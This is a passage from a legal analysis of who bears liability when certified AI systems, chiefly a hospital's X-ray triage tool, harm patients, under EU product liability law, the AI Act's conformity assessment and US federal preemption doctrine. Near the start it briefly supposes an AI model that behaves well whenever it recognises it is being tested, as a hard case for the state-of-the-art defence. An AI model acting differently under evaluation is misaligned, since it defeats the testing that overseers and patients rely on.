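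Whether the state-of-the-art defence succeeds will depend largely on how precisely courts describe the defect. It was known from the start that the system sometimes overlooks a collapsed lung, but perhaps not that it does so when the scanner's new software sharpens the edges of the ribs. If courts always chose the narrower description, nearly every error of an opaque system would be undiscoverable, and providers would benefit from understanding their systems poorly. I expect courts to resist this, and they can rely on the recitals, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

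But that recital is about the test of defect, and Article 11 contains no exception for AI. So a provider could still use the defence successfully for a truly new kind of failure. The strongest case may be a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, since more testing would not reveal the fault. Even then, the defence weakens with each month of real use that the provider could have monitored.

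### When the deployer is the manufacturer

Article 8 makes manufacturers liable, along with importers and some others in the supply chain. A hospital that only uses a system it bought is not among them, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, takes the same view of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. But the definition of manufacturer covers some deployers.

| What the hospital did | Is it liable as a manufacturer? |
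|---|---|
| Used the bought system as supplied | No |
| Used it on patients outside the envelope | Probably not, because the product itself is unchanged |
| Wrote its own triage software and used it on patients | Yes |
| Had a contractor design the software | Yes |
| Put its own name on a bought system, presenting itself as the maker | Yes |
| Retrained a bought system without the provider's consent | Yes, if the modification is substantial |
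| Retrained it with the provider's consent | Probably not, and the provider answers for the change |

The rule in the third row is new in the text. A manufacturer now includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use", and first use in the course of a commercial activity counts as putting it into service. Public hospitals can't avoid this by arguing that their activity isn't commercial, because the recitals include products made for a service financed by public funds. The AI Act's uncertainty about outsourced development doesn't arise in the fourth row, because having a product designed is enough to make someone its manufacturer.

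Product-safety rules determine whether retraining is a substantial modification. Where they set no threshold, the European Union's own definition treats a modification as substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A hospital that retrained the system on its own X-rays and made it worse at detecting small collapses could meet both conditions. It could still escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the system that the retraining had not affected, but this would be difficult with a neural network, because training can change the whole network at once.

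If the contract permits retraining, the modification falls within the provider's control and the provider stays liable for it. Careful providers will probably forbid retraining, or permit it only if they can test the system afterwards.

A deployer that becomes a manufacturer can no longer rely on conformity with the certified operating envelope as a defence. It is strictly liable, and its conformity is only one of many circumstances considered. If it has modified the system, the original certificate was issued for a different product. A deployer that gives patients another company's app is a distributor and is less exposed to liability. It is liable only if nobody in the EU further up the supply chain can be identified and it fails, within a month of being asked, to name such a company or its own supplier.

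### Fault law for every other deployer

The Directive leaves other grounds of liability to national law. In Germany, section 823 of the Civil Code requires anyone who negligently injures another person's body or health to pay compensation. Patients usually also have a treatment contract with the hospital, in which case section 630h of the Code requires a court to presume an error if the harm came from a general treatment risk that the hospital could fully control. The court must also presume that the hospital skipped a medically necessary step if its records don't show it. The first presumption might help B, because a hospital can fully control whether it checks a date of birth. It would help A less, because no hospital can fully control which lungs a certified system misses.

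These patients cannot rely on Articles 9 and 10 against the hospital. The EU has abandoned a planned second directive, on AI liability, that would have given claimants in fault cases access to evidence and presumptions of causation. Wagner approves of that decision. But the result is lopsided, because the rules on proof help claimants most against the provider, while the hospital holds the records of what happened on the day.

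National legislatures also have more freedom over deployers' liability. The Directive would not stop Germany from passing a law that exempted hospitals from liability whenever they stayed inside a certified operating envelope, provided that the hospital was not itself the manufacturer. The same law for providers would breach the Directive.

### Transposition

A directive takes effect through national law, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to bring theirs into force. In mid-2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* described them as still rushing to meet the deadline.

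Germany transposed the directive before the deadline, but later than planned. The government sent its bill to the Bundestag in February 2026, and parliament was expected to finish by the end of May, according to slides from the medical technology association BVMed (2026). Parliament voted on 8 October, the date announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and the act was published on 27 October. The old German act still applies to products released before 9 December.

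Austria's justice ministry sent parliament a draft only on 23 October and took comments until 12 November. On 4 December, Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website. If Austria is late, a patient there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The courts would have to apply the 1988 act, reading it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. Whether software was a product under the old law was disputed. Britain, which has left the EU, keeps the 1987 Act.

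### The four patients and the provider

A's claim against the provider depends on whether a 2% miss rate is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. One miss within the certified rate is hardly an obvious malfunction, so A would do best to ask for the test data on small collapses. If the provider never broke the results down by size, it has no good answer to the hospital's count of one miss in ten. The weekend delay does not reduce what the provider owes, because Article 13 forbids reducing liability when a third party's conduct contributed to the harm.

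B has a better claim against the provider than the envelope suggests. The misuse was foreseeable and the software could have blocked it, so an instruction not to use the system on children may not protect the provider. If the court finds a defect, Article 13 makes the provider liable to B in full, even if the hospital was also careless. In the Florida case, by contrast, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault.

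C can rely on the foreseeable effects of other products, since the provider named the scanners in its certificate and scanners receive software updates. The provider might argue that its system was safe at release and became unsafe only when someone else changed the scanner. Article 11 generally allows that argument, but not where the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, or to the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A provider that could have sent an update or a warning but sent neither will probably lose.

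D's provider can't argue that the defect arose after release either, since it made the update itself. If the provider still has both versions, D can ask the court to order disclosure and have an expert replay the case on both. If the provider deleted the certified version before D complained, D would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult and show that a defect is likely. A rise from eight misses a year to 20 after the update would be good evidence that it is.

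## What conformity assessment under the EU AI Act does and does not settle

In the EU, a "certified" AI system will usually mean one that has passed the AI Act's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Once those rules apply, a provider's system must pass before the provider may sell it. Passing doesn't protect the provider, or a deployer such as a hospital, from a claim for damages. In most of the fields the Act covers, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

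### What the provider has to show

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. The hospital's triage system almost certainly belongs in this group. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight fields, including biometrics, hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The bank's letter-drafting agent is in neither group, so nobody has to assess it.

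The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document it, and design it to keep logs, allow human supervision and work accurately enough for its purpose. Article 9 comes closest to requiring a certified failure rate. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the provider must test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. But the article contains no figures and doesn't name anyone to decide what is acceptable, so the provider decides first. Levy and Perl wanted a public authority to publish the limit before testing began. Under Article 9, the provider of a triage system could set its failure limit at 2% or 5% and pass its own test either way, unless an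 assessor or a public authority objected to the figure.

The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse and whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, so it should have asked how a 15-year-old like B might end up in an adult queue. The provider does not have to address risks that it can't reasonably reduce through design or information. How long A's X-ray waits over a weekend depends on the hospital's staffing, and the assessment may not cover it.

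### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Providers can make the assessment easier by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act, and that the presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard.

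EN 18286 is the first standard to get that far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gives companies a clearer way to meet Article 17, which requires a provider to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, checking and maintaining its products. But a company can follow excellent procedures and still sell a triage system that misses one small collapse in ten.

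EN 18286 may not create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the Act's requirements for systems, such as accuracy and data quality, but Article 17 is in a separate section on providers' duties. A paragraph added in 2026 mentions presumptions for both sections, so the legislators probably meant to include Article 17.

The other standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target. If standards don't arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect.

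Galisai (2026) explains that AI is hard to standardise because systems behave partly at random, depend on their data and change over time, and because the methods for evaluating them are immature. He proposes general standards for processes and evidence, with sector profiles that set thresholds and acceptance criteria. Under that scheme the 2% limit would come from a medical imaging profile, and a court would have a better reason to respect it than a number the provider had picked. With a general standard alone, the hospital could show only that the provider had followed a sound process for choosing the limit.

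### Who carries out the assessment

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A medical device such as the triage system | Usually a notified body, under the medical device rules |
| Face recognition in public places, where standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| The same system, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
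| Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams | The provider |
| An Annex III system that the provider judges to pose no significant risk | Nobody, but the provider must document its reasons and register the system |
| An agent that drafts a bank's letters | Nobody |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms in its recitals that only the biometric systems in Annex III involve one. Providers in the other seven fields certify their own systems. Once standards exist, biometric providers that apply them in full may do the same, which will probably reduce the number of outside assessments.

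Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the self-assessment procedure. Without outside review, the provider verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process matches that documentation. In the alternative procedure, a notified body reviews the quality system and the documentation, and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

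In a lawsuit over a hiring tool, the employer's certificate will be its supplier's own assurance, which is weaker evidence of a careful choice than an outside test. The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best, notified bodies are scarce, and a provider that certifies falsely risks a fine. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven fields, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working.

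Regulated products have their own assessment rules. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, and the 2026 amendment confirms that adding a high-risk AI component does not remove this option. But the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system, so it cannot use the option until these exist. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess the AI in them if the authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

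Under the Act, a provider uses the CE mark to indicate that its system conforms, so the mark alone doesn't show that an outsider has approved it. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, which lets a hospital quickly check whether anyone other than the provider assessed the system. The provider also signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years, and by drawing it up takes responsibility for compliance.

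### New dates, and systems that escape the assessment

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the change to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

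The postponement matters more than it seems to because the rules generally apply to a system released before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is lawfully on the market before then, every later unit of the same type and model is exempt too. If the triage provider releases its system in Germany in 2027 and doesn't change the design, the system may never need an assessment under the AI Act. The exemption also covers deployers, so the hospital would have none of their duties under Article 26. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect some public hospitals.

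The only certificate in A's case might therefore be the one under the medical device rules. That can still be good evidence, but either side would have to check when the system was released before relying on the AI Act's requirements. The exemption also gives a provider a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when a better one is available.

### Updates after the assessment

Where the Act applies, a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not originally plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning after release, and to its performance, need no new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its documentation.

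Suppose the provider committed in its documentation to retrain the triage system every three months and keep the miss rate at or below 2%. If the update before D's X-ray kept to that limit, the provider would need no new assessment. If the update raised the hospital's misses from eight a year (2%) to 20 (5%), the exception should not apply, because the provider had not fixed that level of performance in advance. A commitment only to "regular improvements" would be much harder to enforce. The provider also decides, at least at first, whether an update falls within the exception, and it may learn about the 5% miss rate only from its customers, so until then the hospital's certificate would look valid.

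C's case involves no modification, because the definition concerns changes to the AI system and only the scanner changed. The certificate could remain in force even if C's X-ray was unlike anything the testers used.

Certificates from notified bodies are valid for up to five years for products and four for Annex III systems. A provider's own declaration has no expiry date, although the provider must keep it up to date. Brundage and colleagues warned that audit conclusions can become misleading within weeks, so a certificate valid for years offers little reassurance about a system that changes every month.

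### What the deployer must do

The conformity assessment covers the provider's system, not how the hospital uses it. Under Article 26, the hospital must take appropriate measures to follow the instructions for use, and must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose.

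B's hospital probably broke the first of these duties if it had no age check. But the duty is only to take appropriate measures, so a hospital whose age check failed because of a false birth date could have complied with Article 26 while operating outside the envelope.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A patient in Germany normally has at least three years to sue, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may satisfy Article 26 and still be unable to prove conformity in use when the patient sues.

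The duty most relevant to A applies even to a hospital that has followed every instruction. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to consider that using a system as instructed may present a risk must suspend the system and inform the provider and the public authority without undue delay. Article 79, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, takes its definition of "risk" from EU product-safety law, which covers dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An ordinary 2% miss rate would not normally trigger the duty. Months of complaints about small collapses could, especially if somebody had counted the misses and found one in ten. If the hospital then carried on as before, it would breach the Act even though it was operating inside the certified envelope.

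National law determines how much such a breach helps A's claim. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes people liable for harm they cause by culpably breaking a law meant to protect others. German courts will have to decide whether Article 26 is such a law. Even if they decide it isn't, the duty to suspend would be good evidence of what a careful hospital does.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

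Article 25 gives a deployer all the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last could easily happen by accident. If the bank lets its letter-drafting agent score loan applicants as well, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then produce the technical documentation, set thresholds, run the tests and certify the result itself.

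The bank would need information that only the original provider has. Once the high-risk rules apply, the original provider will have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, as the 2026 amendment spells out. The provider will be exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose models are likely to put such a clause in their terms, and a bank that ignored it would have to certify a system it could hardly examine.

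B's hospital is a less clear case. The triage system was already high-risk, so the rule on changed purposes doesn't apply. Using the system unaltered on a child looks like a failure to follow instructions, and the hospital remains a deployer. But if its engineers switched off an age check so the system would accept children, they changed the system and its purpose, and the hospital may have become the provider.

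### Why conformity is no answer to a damages claim

No provision of the Act releases a provider or deployer from civil liability because a system conforms. Recital 9 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) leaves existing EU rights and remedies "unaffected and fully applicable", including compensation under the product liability rules. Article 26(3) preserves deployers' other obligations under EU and national law, including the ordinary duty of care. The presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers only the Act's own requirements. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a defect after some breaches of safety law, but there is no presumption that a compliant product is free of defects.

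A hospital could argue that the Act stops national courts from demanding more than the Act requires, but this would probably fail, because the Act preserves national obligations and so can hardly forbid courts to apply them. The argument would rest on the first recital, according to which the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless it authorises them to. If a German court held that careful hospitals must recheck every X-ray marked normal, the judgment could look like a new restriction on a system that conforms to EU law. No court has yet decided the point for the high-risk rules, which are not in force.

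Article 82 also counts against the hospital. It covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*). A national authority that finds such a system must require its operator to remove the risk. The provider must take the corrective action on every such system it has on the market, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified (European Commission, *Article 82*). If the authorities that enforce the Act can't treat conformity as proof of safety, a judge has little reason to do so in a damages case.

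### Two proposals that would have changed the answer

The EU came closest to giving a deployer's conformity a formal civil effect in the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for national claims based mainly on fault. Under Article 4, a claimant who proved certain breaches could rely on a rebuttable presumption that the breach had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. For deployers of high-risk systems, these breaches included failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, failing to suspend it when necessary, and feeding it irrelevant data.

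The presumption covered only causation, so the claimant still had to prove the breach and show that the output had led to the injury. B could have proved that the hospital ignored the age limit, and the hospital would then have had to show that the system would have missed the same collapse in an adult. A could not have relied on the 2%, because a hospital that followed the instructions would have committed no breach. But A could have tried to prove that the hospital should have suspended the system after the complaints. Conformity would have spared the hospital the presumption but would not have defeated the claim.

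In July 2024, Commission officials were still considering how to adapt the proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) to the finished AI Act (European Commission, *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD*, 2024). In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

The European Parliament had wanted something much stricter. *Liability for artificial intelligence*, an academic chapter, describes the complete draft regulation in the Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020. The draft made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for the harm those systems caused and required them to carry insurance. Operators could avoid liability by proving force majeure, but not by proving due diligence. Compensation for death or physical injury was capped at €2 million. Under this draft, the hospital would have had to compensate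 A even if it had followed every instruction and nobody had ever complained.

For all other systems, the same draft gave operators a full defence if they could prove they had operated them carefully. One way was to show that the operator had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update. So the Parliament was willing to let conformity in use defeat a claim only where the danger was low. The update requirement would have worked badly for D, whose hospital might have left the tested configuration by installing an update.

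### Who answers for a wrong certificate

A certificate can also be wrong because the assessor did its job badly. The main European precedent is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone, which was cheaper and more dangerous than the medical-grade gel it had declared. The scandal emerged in 2010, and PIP no longer exists. Women and distributors sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified that the implants met the safety rules.

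A French court held TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the breast implants themselves. An appeal court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their compensation (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015).

In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice then ruled on a German patient's claim in *Schmitt* (C-219/15). It held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judgment clarified the role of notified bodies without deciding whether TÜV was liable, as Mezher (2017) noted in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability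 for Notified Bodies*. Whether TÜV was liable depends on national law.

In October 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the 2015 judgment and ordered a retrial. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains that TÜV's French subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw material records. Further investigation might have revealed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence agreed that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that more than 13,000 women were entitled to damages.

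Other appeal courts reached very different results that year, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that the Cour de cassation held in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable because inspections, whether unannounced or prompted by the facts, could have exposed the defect. That seems to demand more than *Schmitt* did, unless the gel purchases were enough warning. *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*, published by Citeline, reports that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim because PIP had deceived it, but a certifier that was deceived can still have been negligent.

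The AI Act's notified bodies will examine much the same kinds of material as TÜV did, namely a company's procedures and documents. They must carry liability insurance unless their state takes on the liability. *Schmitt* suggests that a notified body that had seen the radiologists' complaints about small collapses would have had to investigate. But Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the provider and the public authority, so the notified body would normally hear of the problem only from the provider, which would have a reason to delay if it wanted to keep its certificate.

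For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses conformity itself, so an injured person will have no outside certifier, such as TÜV, to sue. If the provider goes bankrupt, as a small AI company easily might, the deployer may be the only solvent defendant. Releasing the deployer because it stayed within the provider's own limits would then leave the injured person with no one to compensate them.

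## When federal approval bars a claim altogether

In the United States, some federal approvals stop an injured person from suing over the approved system. In Europe, neither the AI Act nor the product liability rules prevent such suits over certified systems. If the triage system's provider had the right kind of federal approval, an American judge could dismiss patient A's claim against it without considering the 2%. But few AI systems have that kind of approval, and it protects the company that makes the system far more than the hospital that uses it.

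### Express and conflict preemption

Most American injury claims arise under state law, and the Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, distinguishes two kinds of preemption. Preemption is express when Congress has written a clause that displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer it because federal law fills the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose. Lawyers call the last two grounds conflict preemption.

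The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 contain the express preemption clause that matters most for medical AI. It forbids states to impose on a medical device any safety requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A manufacturer that relies on it must show that federal law imposes a requirement on the particular device, that the patient's claim amounts to a state requirement, and that the two differ.

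The second step makes sense even though a claim for damages doesn't order anyone to do anything. A company that must pay whenever its design injures someone has a strong reason to change the design, and the award rests on a legal duty that the company has broken.

### Clearance by equivalence

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new device in the riskiest class, which includes replacement heart valves, generally needs premarket approval, for which its manufacturer must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. In 1976, however, Congress let devices already on sale stay on the market. To prevent their makers from having a monopoly, it also admitted new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones, through a route called 510(k) clearance.

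In the Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed in 1990. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982, and Medtronic argued that this clearance amounted to a federal design requirement that Florida law could not alter.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument at the first step. The FDA clears a device by comparing it with an older one, so if the older one was dangerous, the new one may be too. The agency had never formally reviewed the lead's safety, and it had not required the lead to take any particular form. It spent an average of 20 hours on a clearance, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval. It also told Medtronic in its clearance letter that clearance was not official approval and that suggesting otherwise would break the law. A hospital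 that tells a jury its cleared triage system is "FDA-approved" is therefore using a description that the system's provider is not allowed to use.

### Full approval

Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and his doctor tried to widen a diseased artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter. The label advised against using it in arteries like his, and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

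The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) had premarket approval, and the Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer eight to one. On the first step, Justice Scalia's opinion found a federal requirement because approval is specific to the device, and the manufacturer must then make it with almost no deviation from what the FDA approved. On the second, he held that the word "requirements" includes common-law duties unless Congress indicates otherwise. The third step was easy because the lower courts had understood the Riegels to argue that the catheter broke New York law even if it complied with federal law.

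Scalia also defended the result as policy, arguing that a jury sees the patient whom a design injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA must weigh both. The agency once authorised a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those using it survived. His argument is a good reason to respect an error rate that a public authority has accepted, but not an error rate that the provider chose.

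Justice Ginsburg dissented. In her view, Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women, and had aimed the preemption clause at states such as California that ran their own approval systems. She pointed out that the FDA reviewed new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet people had been suing drug companies for decades. She would have let Medtronic show the approval to the jury as evidence of care, the weakest effect the law can give an approval, whereas the majority gave it the strongest by barring the claim.

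Riegel's doctor used the catheter outside its envelope in two ways, but Medtronic still won. Preemption depends on whether the device had an approved design, not on whether it was used within its envelope. The provider of a fully approved triage system could therefore rely on preemption against B, the 15-year-old, as easily as against A.

Ginsburg also noted that the decision left open what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval. This may be the usual case for AI, as with C's scanner software.

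### A pesticide label

In June 2026, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning outside medicine in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, after using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides and approves their labels, and since 1991 it has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The court held, by seven votes to two, that this clause barred Durnell's claim.

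Durnell argued that Missouri and federal law both required an adequate warning. Justice Kavanaugh replied that this comparison was far too general. Before registering a pesticide, the EPA must determine that its label contains every warning needed to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label and can't change the hazard warnings without permission. In Kavanaugh's view, the EPA had already decided what an adequate warning was for this product, just as the FDA had decided on the design of Riegel's catheter.

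Monsanto's main difficulty was a provision that registration is no defence to an offence under the pesticide law. Registration is only prima facie evidence of compliance, which is enough unless somebody contradicts it. Kavanaugh answered that the provision governs the EPA's own enforcement, not state lawsuits, and that Monsanto relied on the EPA's specific determination that glyphosate products need no cancer warning, not merely on registration. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court had declined to block growers' claims that a pesticide damaged their crops, but Kavanaugh explained that the EPA had not reviewed whether that product worked as promised.

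Justices Jackson and Gorsuch disagreed. They reasoned that a requirement is a rule people must obey, and could not see how a registration that is only prima facie evidence could be one. Their best example was an earlier Roundup label, which the EPA approved in 1999 with no warning that the product could leak. The EPA soon decided that the product could leak or spray onto the user, and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. So a company can break federal law while using an approved label, and a state claim that repeats the federal prohibition adds nothing to it. The majority relied on the government's assurance that the EPA does not bring such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the Monsanto fine.

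Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Michael Herz, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) that it rested on one clause of one statute, and that a federal agency's finding that a product is safe does not always leave states powerless. The law firm Dechert points out that the majority listed similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, and expects companies in those industries to benefit. Both can be right, because the ruling strengthens only existing clauses. An AI provider gains from it only if Congress has written such a clause for its product, and no federal statute has one for AI systems in general.

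The distinction between a specific determination and registration alone would matter a great deal if Congress set up a register of certified AI systems. Suppose officials examined the triage system's overall miss rate but never asked about small collapses. Under a law like the pesticide statute, A could argue that they had made no determination about them. That argument would probably fail against a device with premarket approval, because under *Riegel* the approval fixes the whole design, whether or not the FDA examined each weakness.

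### When the only argument is conflict

The federal vehicle safety law shows how preemption works when Congress has kept damages claims out of the express preemption clause. That clause bars states from setting safety standards that differ from the federal one, but a saving clause provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law.

According to the Justice Department's brief, Alexis Geier was wearing her seat belt but was seriously hurt when she drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, DC, in 1992. She sued because the car had no driver's airbag, and lost in the Supreme Court in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc* (2000). The Court held that the federal statute's saving clause took her claim out of the express preemption clause, but that ordinary conflict preemption still applied and barred it.

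They found a conflict in the history of the rule. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints, and had at first required such restraints in only 10% of each company's new cars. It feared a public backlash against compulsory airbags, worried that they could injure children, and hoped to learn which devices worked best. If juries could make every manufacturer without airbags pay, that mix of devices would disappear.

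The Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) shows how narrow this reasoning is. Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 collision while wearing a lap belt in the aisle seat of a minivan. Two members of her family, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The federal rule let manufacturers fit either kind of belt in that seat, so Mazda argued that the case was the same as Geier's. But the department had allowed this choice mainly because it judged that the better belt was not worth its cost there. Justice Breyer observed that most safety rules involve such a judgment, and that if it were enough to bar claims, every minimum standard would become a maximum.

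Geistfeld thinks a state court should accept a public authority's calculation that rechecking every X-ray marked normal costs more than it saves. Under *Williamson*, the calculation alone would not preempt A's claim, so a state that disagreed with Geistfeld could leave the question to a jury.

Justice Thomas agreed with the result in *Williamson* but thought the method hopeless, because the outcome depended on how strongly officials had felt about a choice they allowed about 20 years earlier. He has a point, especially for anyone trying to predict the effect of a new AI rule. The justices also gave weight to the government's current view of its own regulation, which can change. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's position on claims over medical devices has shifted over the years.

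Conflict preemption is weaker still where a company could have made its product safer without prior approval. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld her damages award by six votes to three. Federal drug law has no express preemption clause for prescription drugs like this one, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth, the manufacturer, to strengthen the warning first and seek approval afterwards. To win, Wyeth needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, and it had none.

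The effect of a federal limit can therefore depend on whether the law also bars additional state requirements. Suppose Congress passed a law under which triage software must miss no more than 2% of collapsed lungs. If the law also barred state requirements "in addition to" the federal one, a claim that the system should have missed only 1% would fail. Without that clause, the 2% would look like a minimum standard, and A could go to trial unless the regulators had a reason to want systems that missed that many.

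### Certified aircraft parts

In aviation, certification hasn't barred design claims. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed. His widow claimed that loose carburettor screws had let too much fuel into the engine. The engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, had a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design, and argued that federal law barred her claim.

In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corp.* (2016), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that federal law fills the whole field of aircraft design. Congress had described the FAA's standards as minimums. In 1994 it had also ended most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, a law that would have been largely pointless if certification already barred those claims. In 2018 the court also found no conflict between the state-law claims and federal law, because Lycoming, the engine's manufacturer,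 had ways of getting the design changed and no clear evidence that the FAA would have refused.

The same court had treated the operation of aircraft differently in *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999). It held that federal standards, not state ones, determine whether a crew has flown carefully, but that injured passengers can still recover damages from the airline under state law.

### Claims that parallel federal rules

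Even under an express preemption clause, a state may award damages for breaking a federal rule, because such a claim adds nothing to the federal requirement. State law usually makes the patient prove something more, such as negligence, but the Supreme Court reasoned in *Lohr* that this only makes the state rule narrower than the federal one, and so is no reason to bar the claim.

If the provider of a fully approved triage system shipped a version that differed from the approved one, and the difference caused a miss, the patient could sue. That claim would depend on the provider's conformity to its approved design. The patient would have to identify the breach at the start, probably without having seen the provider's records, and a judge could dismiss a claim that didn't. The Riegels had a similar problem because they raised the parallel-claim argument too late for the justices to consider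 it.

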